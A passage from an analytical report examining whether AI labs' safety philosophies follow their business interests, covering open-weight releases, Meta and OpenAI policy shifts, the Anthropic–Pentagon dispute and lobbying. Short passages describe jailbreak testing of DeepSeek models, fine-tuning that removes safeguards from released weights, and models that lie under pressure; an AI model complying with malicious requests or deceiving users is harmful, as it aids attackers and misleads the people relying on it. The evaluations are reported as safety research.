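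Dario Amodei disagreed with the letter on this point. According to Forlini, he thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. Amodei sells closed models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the doubt is reasonable. Even when both sides have the same model, a defender must find the flaw, write a fix and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. If defenders repair 99 percent of 10,000 vulnerable machines, 100 are still open to attack.

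Zuckerberg answers that the authorities will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. That is plausible for a government but less so for a small hospital. His answer also weakens the case for openness, because defenders can have better models than attackers only if someone withholds those models from the public. He proposed that labs give the government early versions of new models while training continues, so that it can fix critical systems before release. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos to a few partners first.

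How much time defenders have depends on how far open models trail closed ones. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that in June 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the general gap at about four months. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open model was about three months behind and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. OpenAI released Astra, which has a "Critical" cyber rating, in early September, so by that estimate an open model of similar ability would arrive around March or April 2027. Defenders have this head start because closed labs are ahead. If open models caught up, attackers would get each new ability at the same time as defenders.

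The argument is weaker for biology, because nobody can patch the human body as quickly as a server. Zuckerberg wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would rather control the physical materials than the knowledge. He added that if harmful examples began to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". A company that hosts its model could then change it, but a company that has published the weights can't recall them and could apply a new strategy only to later models.

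### Does openness spread power?

Zuckerberg argues more broadly that safety comes from a balance of power, in which many people have AI systems that serve different goals and check one another. He thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict.

The letter's signatories made a narrower claim that is easier to support, warning that a few closed models create single points of failure. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns. A business with its own copy of an open model would not have lost it that way. But if the administration was right about the danger, its power to withdraw the models was valuable.

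The balance-of-power argument mixes up access and control. Meta could give everyone access to a free assistant but keep control by running it on its own servers. Zuckerberg's essay promises free assistants for billions of people, so his philosophy can justify a closed product almost as easily as an open one. Platformer instead criticizes him for redefining AI safety as a question of who holds power, without addressing whether people can control these systems at all. A billion copies of one model might also share the same fault, which would make them poor checks on one another. Zuckerberg wants several labs whose models have different values, which partly answers this concern.

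In a peer-reviewed 2024 *Nature* paper, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West criticised "open" AI, though they accepted that open models can make AI more transparent and easier to adapt. Downloading a model's weights does not provide the computing power, data and labour needed to build the next one, so the same few companies stay dominant. Open release can even strengthen those companies, because developers get used to their tools and improve them for free. They also argued that companies use the language of openness to seek lighter regulation. Companies have some reason to do this in Europe, where the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation rules unless they pose systemic risks (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

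### How much danger does one more model add?

Defenders of open weights usually measure marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine and existing models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, adopted this approach when it asked for comments on open weights in February 2024. In July it concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The NTIA sold no models, so its opinion is more credible than a developer's, but it supports only the modest claim that nobody had shown that the open models of 2024 added much danger.

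Marginal risk is a fair way to judge a single release, but it misses the danger that can build up over a long series of them. Suppose each new open model is 5 percent more dangerous than the best one already available. Each release would look harmless by comparison, but after 15 of them the danger would have more than doubled (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08). An American lab can justify its release by pointing to a Chinese model, and a Chinese lab can then justify its own by pointing to the American one.

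Some existing models set a low standard for safety. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, using a common trick for getting past safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The center had an interest in making American models look good, but DeepSeek's own researchers had admitted part of the problem in a *Nature* paper that month. They rated the built-in safety of their R1 model as moderate and acknowledged that further training could remove a public model's protections. These results show that the models comply with malicious requests, but not that their help would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

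### What a company gains by giving a model away

Two products are complements if people use them together, so a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Suppose a business would pay $100 to have a job done by AI. The computing costs $60 and the model's owner charges $50, so the business doesn't buy. If the model is free, the business buys, and the computing provider receives $60. A company that sells chips or cloud computing therefore has reason to want good free models, whoever makes them.

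The companies that publish or promote open weights gain in different ways:

| Company | Where its money comes from | What free models do for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | Create more customers for chips |
| Amazon | Shopping and cloud computing | Give cloud customers more to run |
| Alibaba | Shopping and cloud computing | Bring developers to its cloud |
| Mistral | Businesses and governments, many of them European | Attract buyers who want to run AI themselves |
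| DeepSeek | Paid access, after early funding from its founder's hedge fund | Win recognition and recruits |
| Moonshot | Subscriptions and paid access | Win users from better-known rivals |
| Meta | Advertising and, since 2026, paid access to its models | Reduce its dependence on rivals and bring in outside developers |

Nvidia is the simplest case. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X, writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". Forlini points out that more models mean more buyers for Nvidia's chips, and that the company may need those buyers because OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for ways to depend on it less. Nvidia can also do well when other open models beat its own. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scores less than half as much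 as Meta's model on a test of office-style tasks. But most people who choose Meta's model will still need chips to run it.

Cloud companies are harder to predict. Harrison argued in 2025 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft favoured closed models because control helped them sell computing power. A year later Microsoft was organising the letter, Amazon had signed it, and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, has said the company gives away its Qwen models partly because people then need cloud computing to run them. The cloud business could explain either position, so FIT proves very little here.

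Companies that enter the market late gain attention by publishing their weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that closed models give only temporary protection against competitors, and that publishing work earns respect and attracts talented staff. He did not claim that it made AI safer. Moonshot published the weights of its main model in July 2025, six months after DeepSeek had become famous by doing so. Companies will evidently publish their weights without a safety argument, which makes it harder to believe that those who do offer one are motivated by safety.

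Late entrants also benefit from distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. In his August essay, Zuckerberg defended the right to learn from anything one can observe. The signatories similarly opposed sweeping restrictions on such techniques in the version on Microsoft's website. Permitting distillation has little to do with whether open models are safe.

AI News (2026) notes that the signatories include direct rivals and organisations with little obvious overlap in business. But most of them buy models, host them or sell something that runs on them, and that stake makes their agreement less useful for the OUTSIDERS test. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told Forlini that it would welcome the price pressure from Chinese models. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, is a better witness. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's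 *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), he calls Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch" but agrees that open-source AI is important for protection against hacking. Lane isn't a perfect witness either, because he belongs to a movement that already favoured openness, but he plainly wasn't trying to help Meta.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta is the best test of CHANGE, because it argued for openness, changed its business, and then changed what it released. Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, along with the weights of Llama 3.1, then Meta's best model. He argued that open models were safer because more people could examine them, and because large institutions with more computing power could keep small-scale criminals in check.

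He was frank about the business reasons. Apple had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He also wrote that Meta, unlike closed developers, did not sell access to its models, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue. By that reasoning, if Meta began to sell access, publishing its best model would reduce its revenue, and the company would probably become less willing to do it.

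| Date | What Meta did | What its leaders said about openness |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Published the weights of Llama 3.1 | It makes AI safer and does not hurt Meta's revenue |
| June 2025 | Bought a stake in Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and reorganised its AI work | |
| 30 July 2025 | Set out a plan for "personal superintelligence" | Meta must be careful about what it publishes |
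| 8 April 2026 | Released Muse Spark without its weights | Meta hopes to publish later versions |
| 5 August 2026 | Sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 | |
| 10 August 2026 | Published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model | It prevents a dangerous concentration of power |
| Autumn 2026 | Released Muse Wonder, its most advanced model, without its weights | Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed |
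| 15 October 2026 | Published the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 | It helps safety work across the field |

Meta's business changed before its argument about openness did. *Life After Llama* dates the Scale AI deal and Wang's arrival to June 2025. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* says the new team prioritized models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for, after Llama had disappointed Silicon Valley. Within weeks, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Meta released its first closed model eight months later. This is the order one would expect if the change in business led to the change in argument.

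Zuckerberg could answer that he had always allowed for an exception. In 2024, he said a large jump in capability might make it irresponsible to publish a model (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Meta did not yet have much to sell, so he did not invent the exception to protect its sales.

But the exception doesn't explain Muse Spark very well. The April model was weaker than its rivals at coding and working independently, the abilities that matter most for hacking, and six months later Meta published the weights of an improved version. If the April model was too dangerous to publish, the October one should have been at least as dangerous. Meta did have two legitimate reasons to consider the October release safer. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model had received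 extra safety training and met Meta's own thresholds for release. Kimi K3, which was better at coding, had also appeared in the meantime, scoring 85 on one test to Muse Spark Open's 76.4, so Meta's model added less to what people could already download.

Waiting to release Muse Spark, and then releasing it, also suited Meta's business. Kimi K3 reduced what Meta could charge for Muse Spark, and once Muse Wonder was ready, Meta had a better model to sell. Either caution or greed might have led a developer to publish Muse Spark in October and keep Muse Wonder closed. Meta had also said in April that it hoped to publish later versions (Fortune, 2026), and it did.

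The licence is better evidence of Meta's motives than the timing. Riley reports that any company selling Muse Spark Open as a hosted service must make a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million in a year. That rule protects Meta's income but makes nobody safer. The licence also forbids use in the military and in critical infrastructure, but it is unlikely to stop someone who intends to break the law.

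Meta also has a new reason to keep people on its own servers. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a tier that costs 92 percent less for input and 95 percent less for output if customers let Meta train on what they send and receive. Meta must value that data highly to offer such discounts, and it gets none from customers who run the open version on their own computers.

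Meta's advertising revenue alone would not have predicted any of these changes. PPC Land puts that revenue at $59.36 billion a quarter and notes that Zuckerberg's August essay never mentions advertising. At the standard price of about $4.25 per million tokens (the word fragments that models produce), Meta would have to sell about 140 trillion tokens of output in a quarter to earn 1 percent as much. Meta was an advertising company in both 2024 and 2026, but its policy on weights changed completely and then partly changed back. To predict this, an analyst would have needed to know about the new laboratory and its plan to charge for models.

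Zuckerberg's August essay is also hard to reconcile with what Meta did next. He wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. About two months later, according to Kitson, Wang said that Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because a lab that sells access to a model isn't keeping it for itself. But if publishing weights makes AI safer by spreading control, it should matter most for the most powerful model, and Meta did not publish the weights of its most powerful model, Muse Wonder.

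The essay did include one new restraint. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. Zuckerberg controls the company, so this restraint won't really be tested until the directors want to stop a release he favours.

### OpenAI's open model

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Its submission to the 2024 consultation called both open weights and hosted services useful ways to release AI, but gave a strong example in favour of hosting. OpenAI and Microsoft had found hackers working for foreign governments among the users of OpenAI's models and had closed their accounts. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the same hackers could have run the models themselves. At the time, it had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2.

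DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, and within two weeks Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August OpenAI published two open-weight models called gpt-oss. By then developers who wanted open weights were choosing DeepSeek and Qwen, so OpenAI stood to win some of them back. The release cost it few sales, because its new paid model, GPT-5, came out two days later and was better.

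OpenAI also published a safety test that addressed the main objection to open weights, which is that criminals would remove the safeguards. Its researchers removed them and trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. It was only slightly better at biology than existing open models.

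This was a much better test than checking whether the published model refuses harmful requests. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own model, though outside experts reviewed the method, and nobody in 2025 could test the model against techniques invented later. The comparison with existing open models is also weak in the way any marginal test is, because each released model, including gpt-oss, becomes part of the standard for the next. Meta was less thorough in October 2026. It published a model card with detailed results, but promised the full evaluation report for later, after anyone could download the weights.

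OpenAI and Meta started from opposite philosophies but arrived at nearly the same practice of publishing a good model and selling a better one. OpenAI therefore gave up little by signing the July letter, though it opposed a ban on open weights even though a ban would have hurt its rivals more than its own main products. Moonshot gave up more when it published Kimi K3, since anyone can now run the model without paying Moonshot. But few Americans had heard of the company before, and the publicity may well be worth more to a newcomer than the lost sales.

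## Does each lab's safety philosophy track its product?

The convergence of OpenAI and Meta suggests that a lab's product predicts its release decisions better than it predicts its beliefs. Three labs are too few to test this, but Google DeepMind and xAI add two more kinds of business, and Safe Superintelligence, a small company, began with a safety philosophy and no product.

### Three more labs

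Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when there was little market for the kind of AI they wanted to build. Legg had already discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders reportedly made it a condition that nobody would use their technology for military purposes.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, is Google DeepMind's fullest account of its safety philosophy. Like OpenAI, they assume that AI will improve without large sudden jumps. OpenAI treats this as a reason to release models to the public, while Shah and colleagues treat it as a reason to test safeguards on today's models. They concentrate on controlling access to dangerous abilities and monitoring models for bad behaviour. Google had less need to argue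 for public release, because advertising paid for its research whether or not the public used its models.

Google's earlier caution also suited its business. By 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but did not offer it to the public, partly because doing so could damage its reputation for trustworthy search results. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival about ten weeks later. Once ChatGPT threatened the search business, protecting it meant moving quickly instead of waiting. Google also loosened its rules on military work. In 2018, after staff protests, it promised not to build AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the promise.

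Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every lab to stop training its most powerful models for six months, and he registered xAI the same month. He argued that an AI built to understand the universe would want to keep humans around because they are interesting. Nobody has built such an AI, so his argument is a guess. It also suits Grok, xAI's assistant, which the company promoted as willing to answer questions that other assistants refuse. Under the honesty standard in xAI's August 2025 risk policy, a model could be released if it lied less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. A lab that relied on truthfulness for safety would have set a stricter limit.

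SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the business has changed a good deal since. AI supplied more than half of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX's AI segment now drives more than half its revenue* (Rogers, 2026). *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts the amount at $7.6 billion and attributes it to computing leases, the coding tool Cursor, Grok, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. Musk earns money from leasing computers to rivals whatever they believe about safety, so his philosophy has little to do with that part of the business. If his views follow his interests, he should start to resist anything that would slow those customers down. In September he responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow the leading labs, though his response didn't require him to give anything up.

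Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would sell nothing before they had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not affect their work on safety. Investors gave them about $3 billion within a year. In November 2025 Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it does. He had moved some way towards OpenAI's philosophy of iterative deployment while he still had no product. His change of mind is better evidence for that philosophy than anything OpenAI can say, although he spent eight years at OpenAI and his investors will want sales eventually.

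### Six labs and four tests

| Lab | Main revenue | Safety position | FIT | CHANGE | COST | OUTSIDERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and paid access, about half from businesses | Iterative deployment | Good | Belief older than the product, but claims grew with sales | Short delays, limits on Astra | Some support |
| Anthropic | Paid access, largely from businesses | Responsible scaling | Good for testing and security, poor for a pause | Rules loosened as they became expensive | Four months without public sales of Mythos; the Pentagon's business | Wide support for testing and audits |
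| Meta | Advertising | Open weights | Good until it sold access | Position moved after the business did | Very little | Divided |
| Google DeepMind | Advertising and cloud computing | Testing, thresholds and controlled access | Loose | Caution faded when ChatGPT threatened search | A late start in chatbots | Wide support for testing |
| xAI | Computing leases, coding tools, Grok | A truth-seeking AI will be safe | Good for Grok, irrelevant to leases | Too early to tell | Very little | Little support |
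| Safe Superintelligence | None at its founding | Sell nothing before a safe superintelligence | No product to fit | Founder moved towards gradual release without a product | No sales in its first years | Little support |

Labs with similar businesses don't always hold similar views, so safety philosophy doesn't seem to track product closely. Google and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising, but in 2024 Google kept the weights of its best models private while Meta published its own.

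Whether a lab sells access to its best model is a better predictor of whether it publishes the weights. Labs that sell access should keep the weights private, and labs that don't can publish them without losing sales. This rule fits OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta in 2024 and Meta in late 2026. It fails for Moonshot and DeepSeek, which sell access to models that anyone can download. These two failures count for more than the six successes, because anyone can find a rule that fits most cases after looking at them.

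The rule also predicts only what labs release and is little help in predicting what they believe. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all keep their best models closed, but each gives a different account of what would make AI safe. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is the hardest to explain by commercial interest, because both sell subscriptions and paid access to closed models, and OpenAI's growing sales to businesses are making the two companies more alike.

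Companies with different businesses, including Nvidia and Meta, have also published safety frameworks like Anthropic's. Meta wrote in February 2025 that it would stop developing a model if it judged the risk critical and could not reduce it. Neither Meta's philosophy of openness nor its advertising business required that commitment.

This is weaker evidence against tracking than it looks, because most of the companies had promised governments such a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The details also differ in ways that suit the companies. Meta's framework uses a form of the marginal-risk test, based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which favours a company that publishes weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written that some of their safeguards may depend on what other developers do. The three have different customers but the same competitors,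 so an interest in not falling behind could have produced this clause in all three policies.

From 2026 the similarity means less, because the law requires it. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January. It requires developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles California's law. Williams and Freund note that all three laws built on the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties. But SB 53 lets each company choose most of what its framework requires, and doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet.

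### What the Pentagon asked for

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, records that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which dropped the promise to pause, took effect the day they met.

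Amodei refused on the 26th. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave a different kind of reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person, though he acknowledged that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He therefore objected to surveillance on principle, while his objection to weapons would lapse if the models improved and somebody built proper oversight.

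OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the next day. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company claimed the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. Yet its contract lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes". The two companies' terms compare as follows:

| | What Anthropic insisted on | What OpenAI signed, as amended on 2 March |
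|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allows it | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires a human |
| Means of enforcement | Limits written into the contract | The contract, OpenAI's own filters and staff, and use only through the cloud |

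Each company's answer resembles its safety philosophy. Anthropic wanted the conditions settled before the department used the model. OpenAI accepted the use, kept the ability to monitor and block it, and corrected the contract within days of signing. The correction improved the contract by covering the purchased data that Amodei had warned about.

The clause on weapons is weaker because it applies only where law or policy requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed. It also argued that an autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon, which a cloud-only agreement doesn't permit. That argument is persuasive for a drone that must work without a connection, but less so for one that stays connected to a base.

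### What refusal cost

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The money directly at stake was small for both companies. Anthropic's head of public sector expected to lose more than $150 million a year from Defense Department contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time at $19 billion and OpenAI's at $25 billion. The expected loss was about 0.8 percent of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's new deal was worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Even if all of that came in one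 year, it would also be 0.8 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

Anthropic stood to lose more business from its other customers. Its chief financial officer told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which means at least a tenth of what the company was then earning in a year. More than 100 business customers had written to express doubts. One financial technology firm halved a $10 million contract, and talks over deals worth about $180 million with financial institutions ran into trouble. The executives had reason to choose high estimates because they were asking a judge for help, but the figures for individual contracts are harder to exaggerate.

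Consumers rewarded the refusal. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The same day, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. These figures cover a weekend, and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so the publicity probably did not make up for the lost contracts at the time. Anthropic nonetheless avoided the feared collapse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, nearly as much as it was earning per year when the dispute began. Nobody can say how much more it would have earned without the dispute.

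By 1 May the department had agreements with eight other companies, according to Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026): SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had accepted "any lawful use". These three accepted the same term despite their different businesses and philosophies. Knowing that a company wanted the Pentagon's business would have predicted its answer in all eight cases, but not in the case of Anthropic, which had wanted that business enough to be the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks.

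The dispute also complicates CNAS's prediction that government buyers would be cautious and so reward safety. The Pentagon may well have wanted reliable models, but it did not want a supplier to limit how it used them. A buyer's caution about risks to itself gives a lab no reason to protect other people from that buyer.

Each side has won one court ruling. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order let the Pentagon stop buying Claude but not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic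 might alter Claude to stop it doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse thought the court was likely to agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

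This refusal is the best evidence on COST for any of the labs. Anthropic knew the threats in advance, refused before the deadline, and risked its main market to keep two limits that its customers had not asked for. A cynic could reply that many of its researchers had joined because of its reputation for caution, so giving in might have driven some of them away. That is plausible, but keeping staff is a different interest from the one its product suggests. The two limits concern what a government does with AI and appear nowhere in the scaling policy's thresholds, so the episode is evidence that the company's leaders will accept losses for some principles, but not that they would accept them for a pause.

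### Lobbying and the charge of regulatory capture

The labs had already divided over state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have allowed the state to sue a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk's support for the bill, which would have covered xAI, is the clearest case of him taking a position against his company's interest. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

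SB 53 required much less. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it followed Europe's code of practice or had an agreement with a federal agency. Both companies already published frameworks of the kind the bill required, so neither their products nor the cost of compliance explains why they disagreed.

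They also disagreed about federal preemption, in which a national law would override the states' rules. OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration for it in March 2025. In June Amodei argued in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The RAISE Act divided them less. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, complained in June that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had expressed support by the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's law in December.

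Campaign money was divided in much the same way. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety laws. The gift shows the company's position, but it is very little evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice, because it was about 0.1 percent of what the company earned in the third quarter.

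David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules written to suit themselves, often rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Amodei answered that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

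The answer is good as far as SB 53 goes. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A penalty that small keeps nobody out of the market, and Clark complained about the RAISE Act on behalf of the same companies Anthropic supposedly wanted to burden. Capture also requires friendly regulators. Within five months of Sacks's remark, the administration was calling Anthropic a danger to national security, and a company that wanted favours from Washington would have tried harder to avoid that.

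Sacks could make a stronger case from Amodei's later proposal to slow every American lab, because a slowdown might protect whichever lab is ahead. SB 53 was also convenient for Anthropic because it made the company's own practice the legal standard. Rivals that had done less had to catch up, while Anthropic could still revise its framework, as it did eight weeks after the law took effect.

### Did the founders choose businesses to suit their beliefs?

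The Navy and Air Force already had most of their weapons when they had to find arguments for them. AI founders can start with the argument instead, since someone who thinks AI is dangerous may start a company whose customers will pay for caution. In that case, a close match between philosophy and product is no reason for suspicion. Founding dates can help test whether the philosophy came first.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit without a product. Its founders wrote that they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and they encouraged their researchers to publish. Within a month, Sutskever emailed colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to powerful AI, and that they did not need to share the science. OpenAI released the email years later, during a dispute with Musk, so it was choosing evidence that helped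 its case. Still, the idea of keeping the technology closed predates the company's first commercial product by more than four years, while the claim that releasing models makes them safer came after that product.

Anthropic's history has the same order. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and he and his colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021. In the summer of 2022 the company had a working version of Claude but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the market leader. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023 and published its scaling policy that September.

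At both companies, a general belief that AI is dangerous came first, then a product, and then the specific doctrine about how to release it. Reverse causation explains the founding of both labs well, as it does the founding of DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence. It explains the two companies' doctrines less well, because each company already had something to sell when it wrote its doctrine. It fails for Meta, which was an advertising company long before its leaders argued that open weights were safer. Musk's case is odd because he asked others to stop training large models in the same month that he registered a company to train them.

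Anthropic's founders also tried to protect their beliefs from the business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Founders who cared only about money would not have needed the trust, though many ordinary founders have also kept voting control.

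But Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's filing played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. By his account, Anthropic also tells investors that its plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Whatever the founders believed in 2021, the business they chose now needs automated research, which Anthropic's own policy lists among the gravest dangers. They may also be fitting their account to the audience they need, as Admiral Raborn did when he courted the Navy's pilots.

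Even if founders clearly held their safety philosophy before they had a product, that would be little evidence that the philosophy is true. People who decided that nobody should build frontier AI did not start frontier labs. Founders whose philosophy forbade them to sell anything mostly failed to raise billions, though Safe Superintelligence is a rare exception. Investors and customers therefore select among sincere people, and the philosophies that survive are those that let a company bring in enough money to operate.

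### Researchers without a lab

If the labs' differences reflect real uncertainty about AI, independent researchers should be divided along the same lines. There seems to be no survey in which they choose among iterative deployment, responsible scaling and open weights, but several include related questions.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, but most wanted more safety research. *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) found two groups among 111 AI experts. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that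 people might not be able to control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all belong mostly to the second group, so their disagreement is mostly within that group.

The practices behind responsible scaling have the widest support. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Jonas Schuett and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society. About 98 percent agreed that labs should test for dangerous capabilities before release and submit to outside audits. This provides little support for Anthropic's approach over its rivals', because OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept those practices too. The sample was also small, and most respondents already worked on the subject.

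Support for gradual release and for openness often comes from the same people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly, that society can adapt as it does, and that restricting access to models would make society more fragile. They have no lab to promote, and they combine two views that OpenAI and Meta have usually held separately. This suggests that the companies' products contributed to the separation.

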